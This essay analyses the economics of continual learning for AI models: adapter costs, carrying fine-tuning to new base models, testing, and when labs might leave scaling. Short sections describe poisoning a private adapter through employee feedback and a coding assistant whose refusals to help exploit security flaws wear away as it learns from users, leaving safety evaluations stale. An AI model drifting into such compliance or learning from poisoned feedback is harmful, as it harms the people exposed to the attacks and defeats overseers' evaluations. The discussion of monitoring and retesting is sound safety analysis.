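As an invented example, suppose the accounting firm's assistant needs 200,000 tokens of background about the firm for every call to the model. Providers give a large discount on recently processed text kept in a cache. At a discounted price of $0.50 per million tokens, rereading the background costs $0.10 a call. If the firm could train the same background into an adapter for $500, including testing, the update would pay for itself after 5,000 calls.

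The $0.50 matches the price OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed for GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Using OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices for newer models gives very different results.

| Model | Cached text, per million tokens | Rereading 200,000 tokens | Calls needed to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $0.20 | 2,500 |
| GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | $0.50 | $0.10 | 5,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $0.08 | 6,250 |
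| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $0.04 | 12,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $0.04 | 12,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.02 | 25,000 |

At $0.20, the firm needs two and a half times as many calls as in the original example. Cheaper caching also comes from engineering, and it makes the frozen model more attractive.

How soon the firm recovers the $500 depends as much on its pattern of use as on the price. Anthropic's caches last for five minutes or an hour. If the firm calls Opus 5.5 only three times a day, hours apart, it pays the full price of $4 per million tokens, or $0.80 a call, and would recover the $500 after 625 calls, or about seven months. If it runs an agent that does ten tasks a day and makes 200 calls in quick succession for each, it pays the low cached price and needs 12,500 calls to recover the $500, but the agent makes that many in about a week.

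The example also leaves out the cost of running the customised version. Suppose each call includes 10,000 tokens of new material, which cost $0.04 at $4 per million. If the provider charged twice the normal price for using the firm's own adapter, the extra $0.04 would cancel the entire saving from not rereading the background at the cached price. The example assumes that the adapter holds the background as well as the text did, which Doc-to-LoRA didn't quite manage even with one document. Updating the adapter every week would cost the firm $26,000 a year.

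Finally, the firm may replace the base model before the update has paid for itself. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. GPT-4 led that index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. To recover $500 in seven weeks at $0.04 a call, the firm would have to make about 255 calls a day.

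Seven weeks is a pessimistic limit, because a firm doesn't have to switch every time another model takes the lead, and the new leader may come from a different supplier. But a firm that wants full control over the weights usually has to start from an open model, and Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. So what the model learns at the firm has to be worth more than four months of general progress.

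### Carrying learning to the next model

If a firm could transfer its assistant's learning to each new base model, it wouldn't have to recover the cost of an update within seven weeks. The simplest approach is to attach the old adapter to the new model. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained further on four kinds of text in turn. At every stage, the old adapter worked less well than it had on the original model, though still better than no adapter.

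Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved the complete set of changes from fine-tuning. They subtracted the old model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and added the difference to the new model:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new model + (old fine-tuned model − old model)

Adding Llama 3.0's fine-tuning changes to Llama 3.1 raised the newer model's score on school mathematics from 56.6 to 79.8 percent, without any training. The developer's own fine-tuned version scored 86.5. A second experiment treated several stages of OLMo 2's training as separate releases. The final stage scored 65.5 percent before fine-tuning. Adding the changes from the stage just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning the final stage directly. Adding the changes from a very early stage lowered the score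 to 19.6, so the method can do serious damage when the models are not closely related.

The addition is impossible for many upgrades because the tables have changed shape. From Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, three quarters of the attention layers became a different type, and the vocabulary grew by 63 percent. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims to convert adapters between model families without data or training. But *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested another published conversion method on an upgrade within one family, and it did poorly.

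*Heirloom* uses the old model as a teacher when the base model changes. It trained personal adapters to tag films the way each of 19 people did, then changed the base model. Starting again with a general-purpose adapter lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points on the two Qwen upgrades. Heirloom's method has the old personal model tag the films again and trains a new adapter to match its probabilities for each tag, without needing the person's original choices. On three upgrades, the new adapter came within 1.7 points of one trained on those choices. The transfer to a 4-billion-parameter model took 38 minutes on a phone and used a fifth of the battery.

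Average accuracy doesn't show everything a user would notice. In one upgrade, the old adapter still loaded because the new model had the same structure. Accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, but the new model with the old adapter got 23 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. An accountant using it would have to recheck work she had already learned to trust.

Choosing among 15 film tags is also very different from making judgements about audits. For writing headlines, training on the person's own examples still worked better than learning from the old model. A new model trained this way also learns the old model's mistakes. A firm that uses a closed model needs the supplier to permit this kind of training and to keep the old version running long enough to do it.

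If the firm has kept its corrections, it can train on them again. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at about four hours each would take 8,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs $16,000, or $8 per adapter. Their method starts from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the changes in the base model, and reaches an acceptable standard up to 8.9 times faster. Transferring narrow skills is therefore already cheap for small models, but nobody has shown the same for a year of varied experience in a frontier model.

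### Checking each new version

If training an adapter costs $8, most of the $500 in the example must pay for something else. Suppose an accountant reads 200 sample answers from the updated assistant and spends three minutes on each. That takes ten hours, which costs $500 at $50 an hour.

She would also miss small losses. If an update lowered the share of correct answers from 90 to 89 percent, the firm would need about 14,700 test cases for each version to detect the drop reliably, or somewhat fewer if both versions answered the same ones. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a point would take more than a million. Average losses per round in the self-distillation experiments were between a tenth of a point and one point, so the losses that might add up over a year are among the hardest to notice in any single week.

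With one shared model, a developer can spread the cost of testing over all its customers. If a provider instead had 1,000 customers and updated each one's adapter every week, it would have 52,000 versions a year to test. Software can run the tests and grade many of the answers, as it does at Cursor before each release of Composer, but someone first has to write tests for what each customer cares about. Baseten expects a market of thousands or even millions of specialised models, and says its infrastructure must, among other things, compare versions and undo bad updates.

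If the firm notices a bad update at once, it can easily undo it by restoring last week's adapter. But if the assistant learns something wrong in March and nobody notices until June, restoring the version from before the mistake would also discard three months of useful lessons. The firm could instead keep all its training examples, find the bad ones and train again without them, but it would have to pay to store the examples and test the result.

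### Privacy and poisoning

If an accounting firm audits two competing furniture makers, a shared set of updates could carry details from one client's accounts into work for the other. A separate adapter for each client prevents this, but it also prevents the assistant from using what it learned about furniture makers in general. Each adapter also has fewer corrections to learn from.

Deleting the original records doesn't remove what an adapter learned from them. Chen, Ni and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in an adapter's training data. If a client asks the firm to erase everything about it, the firm can delete that client's adapter, but erasure is much harder if the client's data went into weights that everyone uses.

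Poisoning means giving a model bad examples or feedback to make it learn something harmful. In a model shared by millions of people, one person's feedback has little effect, but a successful attack reaches everybody. A private adapter limits the damage to one customer, but a handful of employees may supply most of its feedback, which gives each of them more influence over it. Filters and human approval reduce the risk, as do tests if the testers think to look for the harmful behaviour.

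### Safety evaluations that assume a fixed model

A model's refusals of dangerous requests also come from training, and further training can wear them away even without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help a user exploit a security flaw. The user says he is a professional testing his own company's systems, and such claims are often true. If the assistant learns from satisfied users, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects. It might also learn about attacks from legitimate security researchers. After six months, the original evaluation would no longer accurately describe what the assistant refuses to do or what it is able to do.

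Leaving the base weights frozen doesn't solve this, because an attached adapter changes how the whole system behaves. If a government institute spends weeks having experts test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it can't repeat those tests for 52,000 adapters.

The law also tends to assume a finished product. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 base some of their rules on the computing power used to train a model, which becomes a worse guide to the model's abilities if it keeps learning. In his example, a developer carefully trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it, and the developer, who had the expertise, had no control. Until courts or legislators decide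 who is liable in such cases, a frozen model is safer to sell.

The Oxford initiative suggests responses including detailed logs of what a model has learned, separate parts of the model for safety behaviour, and automatic retesting once the model has moved a set distance from the version evaluators approved. KL divergence, which predicted forgetting quite well in small models, is one possible measure of that distance. But a model could stay close to its old behaviour on average and still change its answer to one rare and dangerous question. The initiative also hopes researchers will be able to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals are intact after each update, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

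### Which costs would remain

Engineers are already reducing the cost of storing, training and serving separate versions of a model. These costs are practical obstacles, but modest ones for a large company. They might explain why a provider doesn't offer a personal model to someone who pays $20 a month, but not why large customers can't buy a model that learns their work.

Testing is a different kind of cost, since much of it is needed only because today's updates are unreliable. A firm doesn't check that an accountant can still do payroll after she learns a new rule about leases, but it has to retest its AI assistant, because training on leases can affect anything else the assistant does. If the assistant learns ten skills one at a time and the firm tests every skill learned so far after each one, the firm runs 55 tests. With a hundred skills, it runs 5,050. Baseten argues, without measurements,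 that the cost of continual learning grows faster than the range of things a model knows, and these counts support that claim, at least for testing.

A company can pay for those tests when it can list the skills in advance. Nobody can write a full list for an assistant with the varied duties of an employee, so spending more on tests would still leave gaps. A method whose updates affected only what they were meant to affect would remove most of the testing cost and much of the work of undoing bad lessons and re-evaluating safety. To that extent, the economic reason to keep models frozen comes from a technical weakness in how they are updated.

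Some costs would remain even if continual learning worked perfectly. People can learn bad habits from colleagues, reveal one client's secrets to another, and become less careful over time, so firms pay for supervision and audits. An assistant that learned as well as a person would need supervision too, and a mistake in a shared model would reach far more customers than one employee's mistake.

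## What would make companies search for a different method

More precise updates would save a lot of testing, but a company first has to pay for the research that might produce them. Scott Alexander doubts that the large laboratories will fund much of it while their present method keeps working. He explains why in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the essay that prompted the two readers' exchange about economics and continual learning.

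Alexander is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI and that AGI must therefore be far away. He uses "paradigm" to mean a basic method, such as the transformer. He argues that new paradigms have proved useful when scaling the old one no longer improved results efficiently. Scaling language models still improves results efficiently, so laboratories don't need a replacement and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling ever stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume.

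If he is right, continual learning may not arrive until there is a plateau, but it could follow soon after if companies notice the plateau and at least one of the proposals works.

### How long a new idea might take

Alexander also estimates the wait for a new paradigm directly, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends the law as the default when nobody understands a process well enough to model it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads can make a better estimate, but nobody really knows why scaling laws work or whether they might stop.

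The rule follows from assuming that today is a random point in the gap between two advances. Suppose T years have passed since the last one. The share of the gap that has already gone by is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years whenever that share is below T / (T + t), so

P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

Setting this probability to one half gives the median wait, t = T. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the next advance arrives within a third of the time already elapsed. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so a third of that time is three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and counting from then makes it a little over five years.

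The middle two rows of the table show his figures. The other two rows apply the same formula to an advance as big as reasoning models and to the age of the forgetting problem.

| What is needed | Years so far | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advance like reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| An advance like the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
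| An advance like deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| A cure for catastrophic forgetting | 35 | 12 years | 35 years | 105 years |

Alexander emphasises the chance that a new paradigm will arrive early. He says even someone who insists that AGI needs one should give it a 25 percent chance of appearing within three to five years, about when people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will come. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes "needs a new paradigm" to mean "not in my lifetime". But the same formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as important as the transformer.

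He calls the estimate an upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI systems will soon speed up the work. Both are good reasons to expect a shorter wait, but they don't determine which row to use, and that choice changes the answer far more than any plausible speed-up. Karpathy, who thinks a few big papers would be enough, might pick the top row. Someone who believes Sutton's whole research plan is necessary would pick a lower one.

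The formula also gives a transformer-sized advance less than a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given three months, so Alexander's figure of a few months of confusion can't come from the Lindy estimate. For the confusion to be that short, a workable method would have to exist already when scaling stalls.

### What is ready to try

Researchers have proposed many other methods. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* described researchers who prefer world models, pure reinforcement learning, or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. But not all of these are proposals for continual learning, since even a very good world model could have frozen weights.

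The candidate methods for continual learning are at very different stages. A laboratory could try self-distillation or replay on a model it already has, probably within weeks. Google's Nested Learning would first need a much larger test, and Sutton and Javed's learning rule would require training a new model from scratch.

A few months might be enough to put self-distillation into a frontier model, if its small losses don't add up over many rounds. Training a frontier model with an unfamiliar learning rule, finding out what went wrong and training it again would very likely take longer. Alexander addresses part of this objection by saying that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that the big computers now exist.

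Still, running a new method takes engineering as well as a big computer. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was a larger model of a familiar kind, and a model whose weights change at many speeds, or never stop changing, would presumably need more new engineering.

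The quick recovery Alexander describes therefore assumes that known methods would work if companies put their full resources into them, which is much of what proponents of the economic view are trying to prove. If that assumption is right, a plateau could bring continual learning fairly soon. But if an idea is missing, a plateau would only start the search for it, and the Lindy table is a better guide to how long that might take.

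### When a company should switch

In principle, a company should move money from scaling to searching for a different method when the next dollar spent on the search is likely to return more than the next dollar spent on scaling.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spend, and expects it to bring in $150 million if it goes into a larger training run. Spent on a new learning method, it has a 2 percent chance of success, and success would be worth $5 billion. The expected return from search is

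0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

so the laboratory scales. It should switch once the return from scaling falls below $100 million, which could happen well before models stop improving.

A sensible company would hedge by starting the search before its current method plateaus. If the search takes three years, waiting for the plateau may leave the company with nothing much better to sell during that time. Early research is also cheap. The experiments on forgetting used models small enough to train on a single machine, and the first few million dollars of search probably buy more than the next few hundred million. Google published Titans and Nested Learning while scaling its Gemini models, and Amodei says Anthropic is working on continual learning too. Alexander's claim that laboratories won't risk new paradigms is therefore too strong. They try new methods on a small scale, but they don't appear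 to have committed a frontier-scale training run to one.

A company might also wait too long to search, partly because rivals can copy a success. If the laboratory in the example expected to keep only a fifth of the $5 billion, its expected return from search would fall to $20 million, and each company would have some reason to let another pay for the search. Managers who have committed billions to data centres may also delay, because they would like the next training run to justify the spending. And if investors took a plateau as bad news, research money could become scarce just when the company needed it.

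Reaching the limit of one method doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for another. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of ramjets, a type of jet engine that reaches its limit at around 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody paid to develop the next kind of aircraft, and Scott Alexander remarks that a smart economist could have predicted that no country had enough incentive to cover the cost. AI companies, however, have much more to gain from a better method than governments had from an airspeed record.

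### The precedent of reasoning models

The closest test of what makes companies search for a different method is whether OpenAI started work on reasoning models because gains from pretraining were running out. Developers use rewards to train these models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's index.

| Date | Event | Index score |
|---|---|---|
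| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| May 2023 | OpenAI researchers publish work on rewarding each correct step of a model's mathematical reasoning | – |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, one of its first two reasoning models | 135.8 |
| November 2024 | The Information and Reuters report that returns from larger pretraining runs are falling | – |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 142.7 |
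| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1 | 139.7 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason at length | 141.8 |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5, a much larger model without such reasoning | 137.6 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 150.0 |

Going by public dates, OpenAI was working on reasoning before the reports of falling returns. It published research on the subject about a year and a half before them and released o1-preview two months before them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a motive other than a plateau. According to the essay, GPT-4, which scaling had just produced, turned out to be good at using written reasoning productively, and this led OpenAI to train the ability deliberately.

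OpenAI may have been disappointed by its newer base models long before journalists heard about it, and that may have persuaded it to spend more on reasoning. Pachocki gives no start date or budgets for the reasoning work. But in May 2023 GPT-4 was only about ten weeks old, so disappointment with its successors is unlikely to have started that work, even if it later helped it grow.

GPT-4.5 illustrates the choice between scaling and searching for a different method. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output. Scaling still improved the model, which scored about eight points higher than the GPT-4o of three months before, so Lockwood's notes seem to overstate the case in calling it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". But o1 had already scored five points more than GPT-4.5, so the next dollar was better spent on reasoning. OpenAI seems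 to have reached the same conclusion, since Epoch AI estimates that the company used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably need more than either.

OpenAI's rivals followed quickly, with DeepSeek releasing R1 130 days after o1-preview and Anthropic releasing its first reasoning model 35 days after that. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now trained all major general-purpose models to reason, and that models had improved largely without bigger training runs. They took this as a sign that other clever techniques remained to be found.

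The precedent supports Alexander on how quickly companies would adopt a new method, but not on what would make them search for one. It also applies to only some kinds of continual learning. Reasoning needed a language model and reinforcement learning, which laboratories already had. A continual learning method that starts from an existing model, such as self-distillation, could spread just as fast, but one that needs a new model trained from scratch probably couldn't.

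The reasoning models also had frozen weights. Companies built them because they were the fastest route to better results. If scaling stalled again, companies would weigh continual learning against every other idea for restoring progress, and they might choose another.

### Capability indices in December 2026

If companies did wait for a plateau, most outsiders would look for it in capability indices, which showed no sign of one in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The increase from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 works out at about 15 points a year. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, put the best score at 174 late in 2026, up from 122 for GPT-4 on the version of the scale it uses, or roughly 14 points a year.

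AI companies were still overtaking one another on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

An outsider would need perhaps six months without improvement before seriously suspecting a plateau, because Epoch's margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way and three months of normal progress comes to only 3.5 points.

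Even that could be a false alarm. The best score on the index rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and an observer might have concluded that language models had reached their limit. But Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, two months later.

An index can also keep rising while a model becomes less pleasant to work with. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), thezvi reports that most users' feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would make its next models nicer to work with. An assistant that learned from its user should get better at working out what that user wants, so complaints like these may be better evidence of demand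 for continual learning than the index is.

### Pretraining loss

A laboratory can see trouble sooner in its training losses. In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of log-perplexity figures, which give the average loss per token. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 (a perplexity of about 2.5) for GPT-4, and it has now fallen below 0.8. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

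The loss did not fall steadily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. If the series is accurate, OpenAI's pretraining came close to the plateau that Alexander describes. Yet the company's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch's index in those years, because written reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss.

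The flat stretch may be partly an artifact. thezvi mentions a concern that the series doesn't correct for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted after GPT-4. Suppose a model has a total loss of 910 on a text of 1,000 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.01. That change could hide several years of modest progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is some kind of measurement artifact. thezvi doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data.

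By late 2026, the loss was falling steeply. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. Microsoft tested its own base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so OpenAI isn't the only company at this level. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear as the loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A laboratory that believes this has a strong reason to spend any additional money on pretraining.

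Future loss readings will be harder to interpret. No model can bring the loss to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki expects the loss to improve more slowly near that floor, even though each small gain may then matter more. A flat loss curve in 2028 could therefore mean either that pretraining is exhausted or that it is nearly perfect. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

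### Business results

The business figures are more mixed. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Demand is evidently growing, as Anthropic's revenue also shows, but the share of surveyed organisations reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

Customers' earnings may be flat because agents lack knowledge of each firm's work, because firms are slow to reorganise, or because many have only just started using AI. The 37 percent figure counts any effect, so it would stay the same if the firms that already profited from AI doubled their gains. AI companies are paid for use whether or not the customer makes money from it, so flat earnings would push them toward another method only if customers began to cancel, or to pay extra for a system that learned.

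Researchers have described a failure of this kind. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not exist by 2036. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined models that excel at everything people put into a benchmark or a practice environment but never generalise well enough to do as well in the real world. In his scenario, continual learning has also proved extremely hard. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes everyone, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He thought this cycle might continue for longer than people expect.

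In either case the indices would keep rising, so nobody would see the plateau that the laboratories Alexander describes are waiting for. The warning would be a widening gap between models' scores and their value to employers. The McKinsey figures are consistent with such a gap, though one flat year is weak evidence.

Share prices are a poor measure of whether models are still improving. Thezvi reported that markets fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. In the same newsletter, thezvi credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so investors can't have been worried that models had stopped improving.

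### Reasons to search without a plateau

None of these signals gave a laboratory much reason to abandon scaling at the end of 2026. But the choice also depends on the expected return from searching for a different method, so search can become the better investment while scaling is still going well.

A rival's demonstration would probably raise the expected return from search fastest. If another company showed a large model that learned a job over six months and kept its other skills, the laboratory in the earlier example might raise its estimated chance of success from 2 to 10 percent. Its expected return from search would then rise from $100 million to $500 million, well above the $150 million from scaling. Judging by the reasoning models, other companies could follow within four to six months. But DeepSeek and Anthropic may have been working on reasoning before o1-preview came out, so a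 laboratory with no research of its own on continual learning would need longer, which is another argument for hedging.

Customers could have the same effect by raising the value of success. Start-ups that now sell retraining are testing this, and other companies can learn from the results at little cost. If Trajectory's customers stayed longer and paid more because their models had learned from them, a large laboratory could see what the ability was worth. It would also see the customer lock-in that Patel predicts, and would not want a competitor to achieve it first.

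AI systems that do research are the third possibility and the hardest to predict. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. If AI halves the cost of an attempt at a new method, $100 million buys two attempts instead of one. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the expected return rises to about $198 million, which is more than the expected return from scaling.

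But AI researchers would improve scaling too. OpenAI says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. If that raised the return from scaling to $300 million, the laboratory would still choose scaling. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A new learning method would need a large experiment before anyone trusted it, and making ideas easier to produce wouldn't lower the cost of the chips for that experiment.

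Schulman told Patel that a model may write far more code than a person, but that this doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the weak points still slow the work. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, asked how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He said people tend to assume that huge numbers of fast AI researchers would make up for every other bottleneck. If the gap is large, what those researchers work on matters a great deal, because a company could have a million of them improve the current recipe and still not find a method that learns from experience.

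Finally, companies could agree to stop scaling while it is still profitable. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. If the limit were on perplexity alone, a company that had reached it would gain nothing from lowering pretraining loss further, and would spend its money on other ways to improve the product. Learning after release would be an obvious choice, because it could make a model more useful to a firm without a better base model. But a model that changes in use is harder to monitor, so the limits based on other measurements might be written to cover this kind of learning too. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki has so far not set a first limit or a date.
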